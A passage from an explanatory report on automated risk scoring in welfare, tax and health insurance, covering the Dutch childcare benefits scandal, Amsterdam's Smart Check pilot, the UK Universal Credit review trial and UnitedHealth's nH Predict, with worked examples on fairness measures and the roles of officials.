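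None of the €825 million goes to the drivers. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. Another collective claim, described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, concerns the automated systems that set drivers' pay and allocate rides. The claimants allege that two-thirds of the British drivers in their data lost an average of £5,337 a year in income.

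## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: what the risk model did and what officials did

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (the *toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay whole years of benefit, often over small errors. The cabinet resigned over it on 15 January 2021. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims.

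The tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and the model discriminated. But officials picked out many of the worst-treated families without it, and the size of the debts came from a reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Accounts abroad often describe this as a scandal about an algorithm because of the model's role in choosing applications.

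### How a small error became a large debt

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare, with a larger share for lower incomes. The tax authority's benefits office pays it monthly in advance, using the parents' own estimates, and settles the final amount after the year ends. For years, if parents couldn't prove they had paid the whole childcare bill, including their own share, the office concluded that they had no right to any benefit for that year and reclaimed all of it.

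In an invented example, a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 80%, so the office advances her €9,600. She can later prove only €11,500 in payments. If the benefit were based on her proven costs, she would be entitled to €9,200 and owe €400, but under the all-or-nothing reading she owes the full €9,600.

More generally, let $C$ be the cost, $P$ the smaller amount that the parent can prove, and $c$ the share that the benefit covers. A proportionate reclaim is $c(C-P)$ and an all-or-nothing reclaim is $cC$, so the strict reading multiplies the debt by

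$$\frac{C}{C-P}$$

which is 24 in the example. The smaller the parent's mistake, the more disproportionate the reclaim.

Parents who appealed usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the strict reading of the law. On 23 October 2019 it changed its position and held that a parent who had paid part of the childcare cost could be entitled to part of the benefit, and that the office could weigh a family's circumstances before reclaiming money.

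Collection made the debts worse. If the office decided that a parent had acted with "intent or gross negligence", it refused the usual payment plan and demanded the money at once. It also deducted debts from other benefits. Joop's *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, an opinion piece on a broadcaster's website, describes how parents borrowed, sold their homes below market value, or gave up work because they could no longer afford childcare. Parents who gave up work then found it even harder to repay.

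The Hague district court ruled on an extreme case in November 2026. The partisan news site De Dagelijkse Standaard summarises the judgment in some detail in *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. According to the article, the office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother over eight benefit years, and part of that was justified. The office took money from her rent and health benefits, and from 2017 to 2022 it seized part of her wages, which left her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this.

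### How the risk model chose applications

The tax authority began using its risk classification model in 2013, according to a press article reposted by the AI Incident Database. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as scoring applications by "the risk of inaccuracy". Inaccuracy is a wider category than fraud, since it includes a parent's mistaken estimate of next year's income.

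The model learned from past applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect. It then scored new applications, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. The score was a recommendation to open a file, and an official still had to find something wrong in it.

Officials were not told why the model had flagged an application. If they had known that, say, a sudden jump in childcare hours had raised the score, they could have asked the parent about the hours and closed the file. Without a reason, they had to check everything, and a thorough search of a year's invoices is quite likely to turn up some discrepancy. Under the strict reading of the law, almost any discrepancy was enough to deny the benefit.

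The strict reading may also have affected what the model learned. If the office had classed an old application as incorrect because €500 was missing, the model learned to pick out similar parents, and it could not distinguish confused parents from dishonest ones.

### What the authorities did with nationality

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that this indicator gave applicants without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. Nationality has no bearing on whether someone has paid a childcare bill. At most, it could have correlated with errors in the old cases, for example because officials had checked foreign parents more often or because the forms were harder for people who read little Dutch.

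A parent with both Dutch and Turkish passports would have counted as Dutch under this yes/no indicator, but many accounts confuse it with dual nationality. The article in the AI Incident Database, for instance, calls dual nationality a big risk indicator. The complaint about dual nationality was mainly that the tax authority kept records of it at all. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, the authority should have erased those records in January 2014, but its systems still listed 1.4 million people with a second nationality in May 2018. Officials looking into suspected organised fraud also used applicants' nationality in their searches, so a record with no role in the law could still influence whom they investigated.

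Deleting the indicator would not necessarily have made the model fair. *Xenophobic Machines* explains that a postal code can act as a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with nationality or ethnicity. Low income was another risk indicator, according to the article in the AI Incident Database. Poorer families also received the largest benefits, so an all-or-nothing reclaim cost them the most.

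### The investigations that officials ran themselves

In 2013 Dutch television reported that Bulgarian gangs had been defrauding the benefits system. Parliament demanded tougher action, and the tax authority set up a special team to pursue "facilitators", mainly childminding agencies suspected of helping parents make false claims. When officials suspected an agency, they investigated its customers as a group. They stopped the parents' benefits before demanding large numbers of documents, and often rejected what the parents sent.

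The best-known of these investigations, CAF 11, concerned an agency in Eindhoven. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in the investigation, and in 2019 an official advisory committee found that the office had shown "institutional bias", meaning that it had presumed a whole group guilty. Using the agency was enough to put a parent under suspicion, without any risk score.

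In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, much as Australian officials had not acted on their lawyers' warnings about Robodebt. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for compensating the victims.

### What would have happened without the model

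Amnesty International has described the model's role in two different ways, the second of which is easier to defend. In its press statement, it said that racial profiling was built into the system and that the tax authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents "as a result". In a Dutch Q&A on the same report, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), it called the model a small but important part of the scandal that had received too little attention.

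The criteria by which the state now recognises victims also point to the officials. They appear in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter that Palmen sent to parliament in July. A parent may qualify as a victim of bias if the office did one or more of these things:

- stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case
- asked for too wide a range of documents
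- ran a zero-tolerance investigation
- failed to ask again when information was missing
- refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity

All five compensation criteria concern how officials handled a file, regardless of how they selected it. A parent picked at random and treated the same way would therefore equally count as a victim. This doesn't prove that the selection was harmless, since the criteria exist to award compensation, not to divide up blame.

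A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how the causes combined. Suppose the office can check 5,000 applications a year, and that 10% of all applications contain an error worth €400, as in the earlier example. Checking at random finds 500 of them. Suppose the model does better, and 30% of the applications it picks contain such an error, which makes 1,500. The office then reclaims these totals:

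| | Proportionate reclaim (€400 each) | All-or-nothing reclaim (€9,600 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | €0.2 million | €4.8 million |
| Checks chosen by the model | €0.6 million | €14.4 million |

Removing the model cuts the harm by two-thirds, while removing the strict reading cuts it by 96%. The numbers are made up, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them, because the legal rule multiplied each debt by such a large factor. In the table, a model that was better at finding real errors did more damage, so the usual remedy of improving precision would not have helped. Such a model sent more people with small errors to an office that punished small errors severely.

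The table doesn't show who was checked. Suppose there are 200,000 applications, a tenth of them from people without Dutch nationality. Random checks would reach 500 of those people. If the model flags them at three times the rate of Dutch applicants, checks reach 1,250 of them and 750 fewer Dutch applicants than random checks would. That shift is discrimination whatever the total, and it is the part of the harm that the model most directly caused. But officials who searched by nationality on their own initiative could have caused some of it without the model.

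The official totals of victims don't separate the parents whom the model flagged from those caught in group investigations or ordinary checks, so the share of cases due to each is unknown. The model may also have let the office check more applications than it would otherwise have attempted, in which case the calculation understates its effect. On the available evidence, though, the accounts that mainly blame the law and the officials are more convincing. If the rule had been proportionate, the same model would have led to unfair checks and many small bills. The strict rule and the group investigations would have caused a scandal even without the model.

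### How far anyone chose the result

The affair fits the second sense of emergent decision-making fairly well, an outcome that no participant chose. Suppose the mother with the missing €500 doesn't have a Dutch passport. The developers included a citizenship indicator in the model because they expected it to help find errors, and the model scored her application as risky. The official who reviewed it found a real shortfall and applied the rule as the courts interpreted it. A collector saw a large debt, suspected gross negligence and refused a payment plan, so the computer system took the money from her rent benefit. A judge then found that the official had followed the law. Any of these people could have said that someone else had made the important choice. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

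From November 2013 to February 2020 the tax authority kept a blacklist of suspected and proven fraud, the FSV, with details of at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses. Staff consulted it when they assessed benefit claims, designed risk models and decided whether to fine someone with a benefit debt. An unproven tip could therefore count against a person several times, in judgements that looked separate.

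Nobody set out to ruin tens of thousands of families, but officials chose to treat a childcare agency's customers as a group, and ministers and parliament chose to press for results against fraud. From 2017, those in charge also had the Ombudsman's report and Palmen's memo, which described the harm this was causing, and they chose to let it continue.

### The inquiries and the fines

Two parliamentary committees investigated. The first questioned ministers and officials in public and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned a month later, but Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister and led the next government. The second committee held a full inquiry into two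 decades of anti-fraud policy. In its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), it also criticised all three branches of the state and warned that the same thing could happen again.

The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the use of nationality. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million, in part for keeping records of Dutch people's second nationality without a legal basis from at least January 2016 to June 2020. The authority called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", as translated in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The government did not contest the substance, and Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) states that it had endorsed the authority's conclusions in 2020. On 12 April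 2022 the authority imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over the FSV register, according to *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline of privacy cases by the law firm Holla. The register lacked a legal basis, contained incorrect data and was poorly secured.

It is hard to see whom these fines were meant to deter. Nextens, a publisher for tax advisers, remarked that the larger one was in effect the government fining itself. The fines total €6.45 million, less than a thousandth of what the state had spent on redress by the end of 2025.

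In its August 2025 letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax authority to draw up a plan for testing the automated selection tools it now uses, including against Article 22 of the GDPR. The plan arrived on the deadline of 1 December, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). Article 22 is hard to apply to these tools because it covers automated decisions, and a tool that only proposes files for checking doesn't obviously make one. The *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores would help a taxpayer argue that it does, but only if staff rely heavily on the score.

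### Who counts as a victim, and what they have received

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had asked for redress, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report to parliament. By then the state had assessed nearly all of them and recognised 63% as victims. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000. The state sets damages at 25% of the amount the parent lost, plus €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted, and parents whose total exceeds the minimum receive the higher sum. The average award was €40,418, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000.

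These awards added up to just over €1.7 billion. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion, since it also includes debt relief, help from municipalities, and separate schemes for children and former partners. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in all, according to official answers to members of parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

The quick first assessments were unreliable. According to the same answers, officials initially failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom they accepted after a fuller review, about a third of all recognised victims. The fuller review took more time, used more information and let parents tell their own story. The benefits office had offered none of this the first time. The review was also slow. Courts set the redress agency a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

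Not everyone agrees that all 43,753 are victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, relying on seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), NRC also reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings and that the extra cases had delayed help for the real victims. At the minimum award, compensating 20,000 parents by mistake would have cost €600 million.

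Much of the argument is about the office's letters to parents. If the office can't show that it wrote to a parent before it stopped the benefit, that can count as stopping it without an individual assessment, much as missing paperwork once counted against parents. Palmen's letter of July 2026 calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argues that mailing records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. That is a fair objection to using the records to strike people off the list, but it neither confirms nor refutes NRC's number. Only assessing everyone again would settle it, and she has ruled that out because it would frighten parents who have been promised that they can keep the money.

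Many parents are still waiting for damages beyond the standard award. More than 20,000 had applied by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 applications. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* reported in September that the foundation handling many of these claims was finishing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675. The government aims to complete financial redress by the end of 2027, but Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* says the government will probably miss that target.

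Children have received fixed sums of €2,000 to €10,000, depending on their age. In the case of the mother who lost her home twice, the Hague court ruled on 25 November 2026 that her three children could still claim their own damages despite these payments. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of questions to the government, three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), describe the judgment as making the state liable for the children's harm. The judgment may not apply to many other families. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard, the judges relied on the state's duty to consider children's interests and treated the family as exceptional because of the very large sums and the eight years involved. Other children would have to prove that the state was careless towards them too.

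### Children taken into care

Counts of children the authorities removed from affected families have risen steeply. Nederlands Dagblad's *Ruim 1100 kinderen van gedupeerden toeslagen uit huis geplaatst* reported Statistics Netherlands' first count, which was 1,115 for the years 2015 to 2020. At the time of that count, the state had recognised far fewer victims. EenVandaag's *Dochter toeslagenouders Jurgen en Gerda na tien jaar nog steeds niet thuis* puts the figure at more than 3,500, and its later report *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* mentions recent estimates of nearly 5,000. Other children left home under nominally voluntary arrangements. Gerda and Jurgen Deceuninck agreed to give up two small daughters for what they thought would be six weeks while they sorted out their finances. The couple were without the girls for ten years, and for much of that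 time could see them for only 16 hours a year.

These are counts of children from affected families, and they don't show how many would have stayed at home if the tax authority had left their parents alone. EenVandaag writes that the authorities wrongly removed the 3,500 because of the scandal, but the evidence doesn't establish that. A committee chaired by Mariëtte Hamer concluded in 2025 that the affair had played a large role in many removals. Its explanation, which is plausible, is that debt put families under severe stress and child protection agencies often judged that the children would be better off elsewhere. Rijksoverheid's *Staatscommissie overheidsingrijpen in gezinnen van start* (2026), a government announcement, accepts the committee's conclusion.

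An earlier study by Statistics Netherlands, from 2022, however, compared affected families with otherwise similar ones and found no sign that the affair had, in general, made child protection measures more likely. Both findings can be right. The comparison measured an average, and the affair could have led to removals in hundreds of families without shifting that average much, particularly if many of the others already had serious problems. Only the individual files can show what the agencies knew about a family's debts and how much weight they gave those debts.

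Researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready to reassess those files since 2022, but the government has not agreed to their plan. In late 2026 about 300 of the children petitioned parliament for it. Of the 1,365 children who had registered with a support team for these families, 73 were back home. A new state commission, which Hamer also chairs, is examining when the government should intervene in families and is due to report by April 2028.

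## Amsterdam's Smart Check: an attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a welfare fraud model, in 2019, the year the Dutch learned that the tax authority had used such a model in the childcare benefits scandal. The city wanted Smart Check to be fair and tested it for bias before using it. It corrected the bias it found, then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the model was biased in the opposite direction, and the city ended the project that November.

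Smart Check is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and internal papers to journalists. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the people involved, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistical results. Both come from an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and gave them the totals. The officials could not exactly reproduce some of their earlier results, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

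### What the model was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a doubtful one to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced, which may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

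Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people may have to repay benefits when the city discovers an error late.

The model only made recommendations. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked each flag, another investigated, and someone in a different department decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

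The model used 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier welfare claims. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what raised a score. Officials who checked childcare benefits had no such explanation of their scores. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

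### How past investigations shape a model

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Such files record whom officials chose to investigate and what they concluded, and both can skew a model's predictions.

Suppose 1,000 people from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south apply for welfare, and 100 applications from each district contain an error. Officials investigate 160 northerners and 80 southerners and find errors in half of each group, which is 80 in the north and 40 in the south. If the city then counts everyone else as error-free, its model will treat northerners as twice as risky.

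Amsterdam avoided this mistake by training only on people whom officials had investigated. In the example, half of the investigated cases in each district are faulty. But if officials investigate southerners on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of their cases turns out to be faulty, and this approach makes southerners look safer than they are.

The investigators' conclusions can also be biased. An investigator might treat a missing bank statement as suspicious when the applicant is foreign and as an oversight when the applicant is Dutch. The model would then learn to treat features common among foreign applicants as suspicious, even though nationality is not one of its inputs. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

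More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only around 7% of applicants. A model trained on such a mix can easily overestimate how common errors are.

One remedy is to investigate some people at random, because otherwise a model can end up learning from cases it selected itself. The Normative advice commission's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, a report on re-examining Dutch welfare recipients, recommends combining several selection methods, including random samples.

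### Which errors to equalise

The city decided that Smart Check would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of applicants in every group. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depends on that choice:

| Measure | Dutch nationality | No Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
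| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Applicants without Dutch nationality fared worse on every measure except the last, by which the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The city argued that this measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. It preferred to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, because the harm came from those investigations.

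The measures conflict because officials judged a smaller share of applications worth investigating in one group than in the other. The figures in the table imply about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others, and these rates may reflect biased judgements.

A simpler, invented example shows why no adjustment can remove the conflict. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In A, 10% of the applications contain an error, and in B 20% do. The model finds 60% of the errors in both groups. In the middle column, error-free applicants in B are as likely to be flagged as those in A, and in the last column, the model has the same precision for B as for A.

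| | A | B, equal wrongful suspicion | B, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Faulty applications flagged | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Error-free applications flagged | 90 | 80 | 180 |
| Share of error-free applications flagged | 10% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Precision | 40% | 60% | 40% |

If the model flags error-free applicants at the same rate in both groups, its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is higher in B because B contains more errors. To lower B's precision to A's without missing more errors, the model would have to flag 180 error-free applicants in B. An error-free applicant in B would then be more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in A.

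The two measures can agree only if something else gives way. Let $p$ be the share of applications with an error, $s$ the share of those that the model flags, $f$ the share of error-free applications that it flags, and $q$ its precision. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives

$$f = s \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-q}{q}$$

If $f$ and $q$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, $s$ must differ too. In the example, the model could flag 80 error-free applications and 53 faulty ones in B. Wrongful suspicion and precision would then be the same as in A, but the model would miss 73% of the errors in B, compared with 40% in A. The conflict disappears only if the model never flags an error-free application.

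The mathematics rules out eliminating bias on every measure at once, but better data could reduce a poor model's bias on several of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it concludes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

The city's measure also has a weakness, because it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including those whose applications contain errors. In the middle column, the model wrongly flags 9% of all applicants in A and 8% in B. By the city's measure, the model is slightly unfair to A, although applicants who made no mistake have the same 10% risk of being flagged in both groups.

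### Correcting the bias

In May 2022 the city ran the original model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

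The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' bias ran in the opposite direction to the model's, making them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the nationality bias, the city's data scientists gave less weight in training to non-Western applicants' "investigation worthy" cases and more weight to their other cases, and did the reverse for Western applicants. For example, 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western ones might carry that label. Counting each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as about 1.19 would lower the labelled share of the non-Western cases to 52.5%, and weighting the Western cases the opposite way would raise their share to the same level. Features that mainly distinguish the two groups would then be less useful for predicting the label.

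On the 2022 test data, the corrected model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people. The correction made things worse for them, and the city had not checked for that effect.

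Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, criticised the method. He wrote to officials that even if the model treated migrants fairly overall, it might discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Bias is also harder to detect in these smaller groups.

### The live pilot

The city used the corrected model on incoming applications for about three months in 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The register entry gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse gives them as June to August.

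The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. The share of investigations that found something barely changed.

How the model compared with caseworkers during those months is less certain. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers relies on figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

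The model probably flagged too many people because it was trained on cases in which more than half the people seemed worth investigating, which made a cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, asked for about 12 more months of testing, and this uncertainty is one reason to take his request seriously. But he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and further tests would have exposed more applicants to needless investigations.

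Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Whether the city should have tried

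On one reading, the safeguards worked. The city stated in advance what would count as success, published a description of the model, measured its results and withdrew it within months. In the childcare affair, by contrast, parents waited years for officials to act on warnings.

The people the model would have scored had wanted the city to stop much earlier. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later described the council's contribution as "valuable input",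 a description that omits its call to end the experiment.

The 3% figure supports the council's argument, because if only 3% of applications contained an error, about 16% of the flags from the invented model above would be correct. But the figure also counts against having caseworkers screen every application, which they continued to do after the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had returned to a process its own tests had shown to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, replied that her group had always called the old process discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

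De Zwart doubts that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and better testing can't resolve that objection. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the money might have paid for more staff to contact people personally. She and her colleagues learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

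The tests did stop a system that many officials wanted to keep. However, the city could probably have found the same faults without putting applicants at risk, by scoring the 2023 applications in the background while caseworkers decided whom to investigate. The pilot also doesn't prove that every such model must fail, since this one had a badly set cut-off and unrepresentative training data. Even so, Bodaar, who had hoped Smart Check would show that the city could "do fair", said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

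### Rotterdam and France

Rotterdam took far fewer precautions. According to *rotterdam risk score*, a short account of its model, the city scored welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the model ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch. Journalists obtained the model and tested it with realistic profiles to see which characteristics raised the score. In van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes's (2025) summary of the results, a non-Dutch mother in financial difficulty was among the highest-risk profiles, and her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch. These tests show what the model responded to, but not how often it was wrong about real people. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) adds that recipients did not know whether the city had put them on its list or why.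 Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The Pulitzer Center article says the 2023 investigation forced the city to suspend the system, but if the dates above are right, Rotterdam had stopped using it two years earlier.

France's national social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, so it can't know whether the model wrongly flags some groups more often than others. By June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming the algorithm discriminated against disabled people and applicants with low incomes.

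### Britain's trial on Universal Credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed in 2026 that it was testing a machine learning model to pick Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the model is part of Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff check whether existing claims are correct. The department says that staff will always decide each case and that the model only helps them choose which cases to examine.

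There is a financial case for the trial. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) estimates that DWP overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25. The reviews saved £581 million in their first three years, 11% more than the department had expected, and the department now puts the total at £1.7 billion.

Most reviews find nothing wrong. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, reported that only 21% identify payment errors. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* gives a similar figure, with staff having found something incorrect in 243,600 of 1,149,940 reviews. The National Audit Office reported that the rate fell from 32% in the first year to 24% in the second and 20% in the third, which was below the department's expectation. The rate probably fell partly because the programme had grown enormously and reached less suspicious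 claims.

This 21% describes the results of the review programme, not the precision of the model on trial. It could even support the case for the model. If better selection raised the rate to 30%, staff could find the same number of incorrect claims with about 812,000 reviews, roughly 338,000 fewer. Claimants would benefit only if the department carried out fewer reviews, but it might instead keep the number the same and look for more errors.

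Staff clear about four in five claimants, so their review seems to be more than a formality. The burden on claimants begins earlier, when the department selects a claim. According to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, claimants have 14 days to supply evidence, which can mean searching for documents that are years old, and they risk losing the benefit if they fail. The Administrative Fairness Lab wants DWP to explain why it has chosen someone, ask for less paperwork and review nobody more than once a year. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the programme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants. Jed Meers, who co-wrote it, is also a researcher at the Lab.

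The group also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. Unlike Amsterdam, the department is keeping some of the model's criteria secret because it fears publishing them would help people cheat.

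In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how the results differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The minister Lilian Greenwood replied that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no breakdown by group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Her answer is consistent with the trial because DWP doesn't class Universal Credit reviews as fraud investigations.

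## Care denials by American health insurers

Like the British benefits department, UnitedHealth says that its software only advises the people who decide. The software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Since November 2023, patients' families have been suing UnitedHealth, claiming that nH Predict in effect decided when the company stopped paying.

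The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare the government pays for care directly, while in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide the benefits. These insurers can require approval before treatment and can stop covering a stay they no longer consider medically necessary.

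### From six million patients to a review date

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. The process runs like this:

1. nH Predict compares the patient with a database of about six million earlier patients.
2. It estimates how many days the patient will stay, how much they will recover and what help they will need at home.
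3. A care coordinator, for example a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help set dates for reviewing whether the stay is still necessary.
4. On each date the coordinator collects the facility's records. The coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a doctor, but cannot refuse coverage.
5. The doctor, whom naviHealth calls a medical director, approves more days or ends the coverage.

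The size of the database comes from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The description of the other steps comes from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing that relies on statements by the company's staff. According to the filing, medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The families dispute this and say coverage ended when the software predicted it should.

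Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other things, the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there. That depends on the patient's present condition, whereas nH Predict estimates the length of a stay from how long similar patients stayed. Suppose it finds 1,000 similar patients, half of whom had left by day 20. Twenty days is then a sound prediction, but an insurer that stopped paying for everyone on that day would cut short the stays of the other 500.

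Like Amsterdam's fraud model, the software can also repeat past errors. If insurers ended many of the earlier stays too soon, it will treat those shortened stays as normal.

### What a 1% target does

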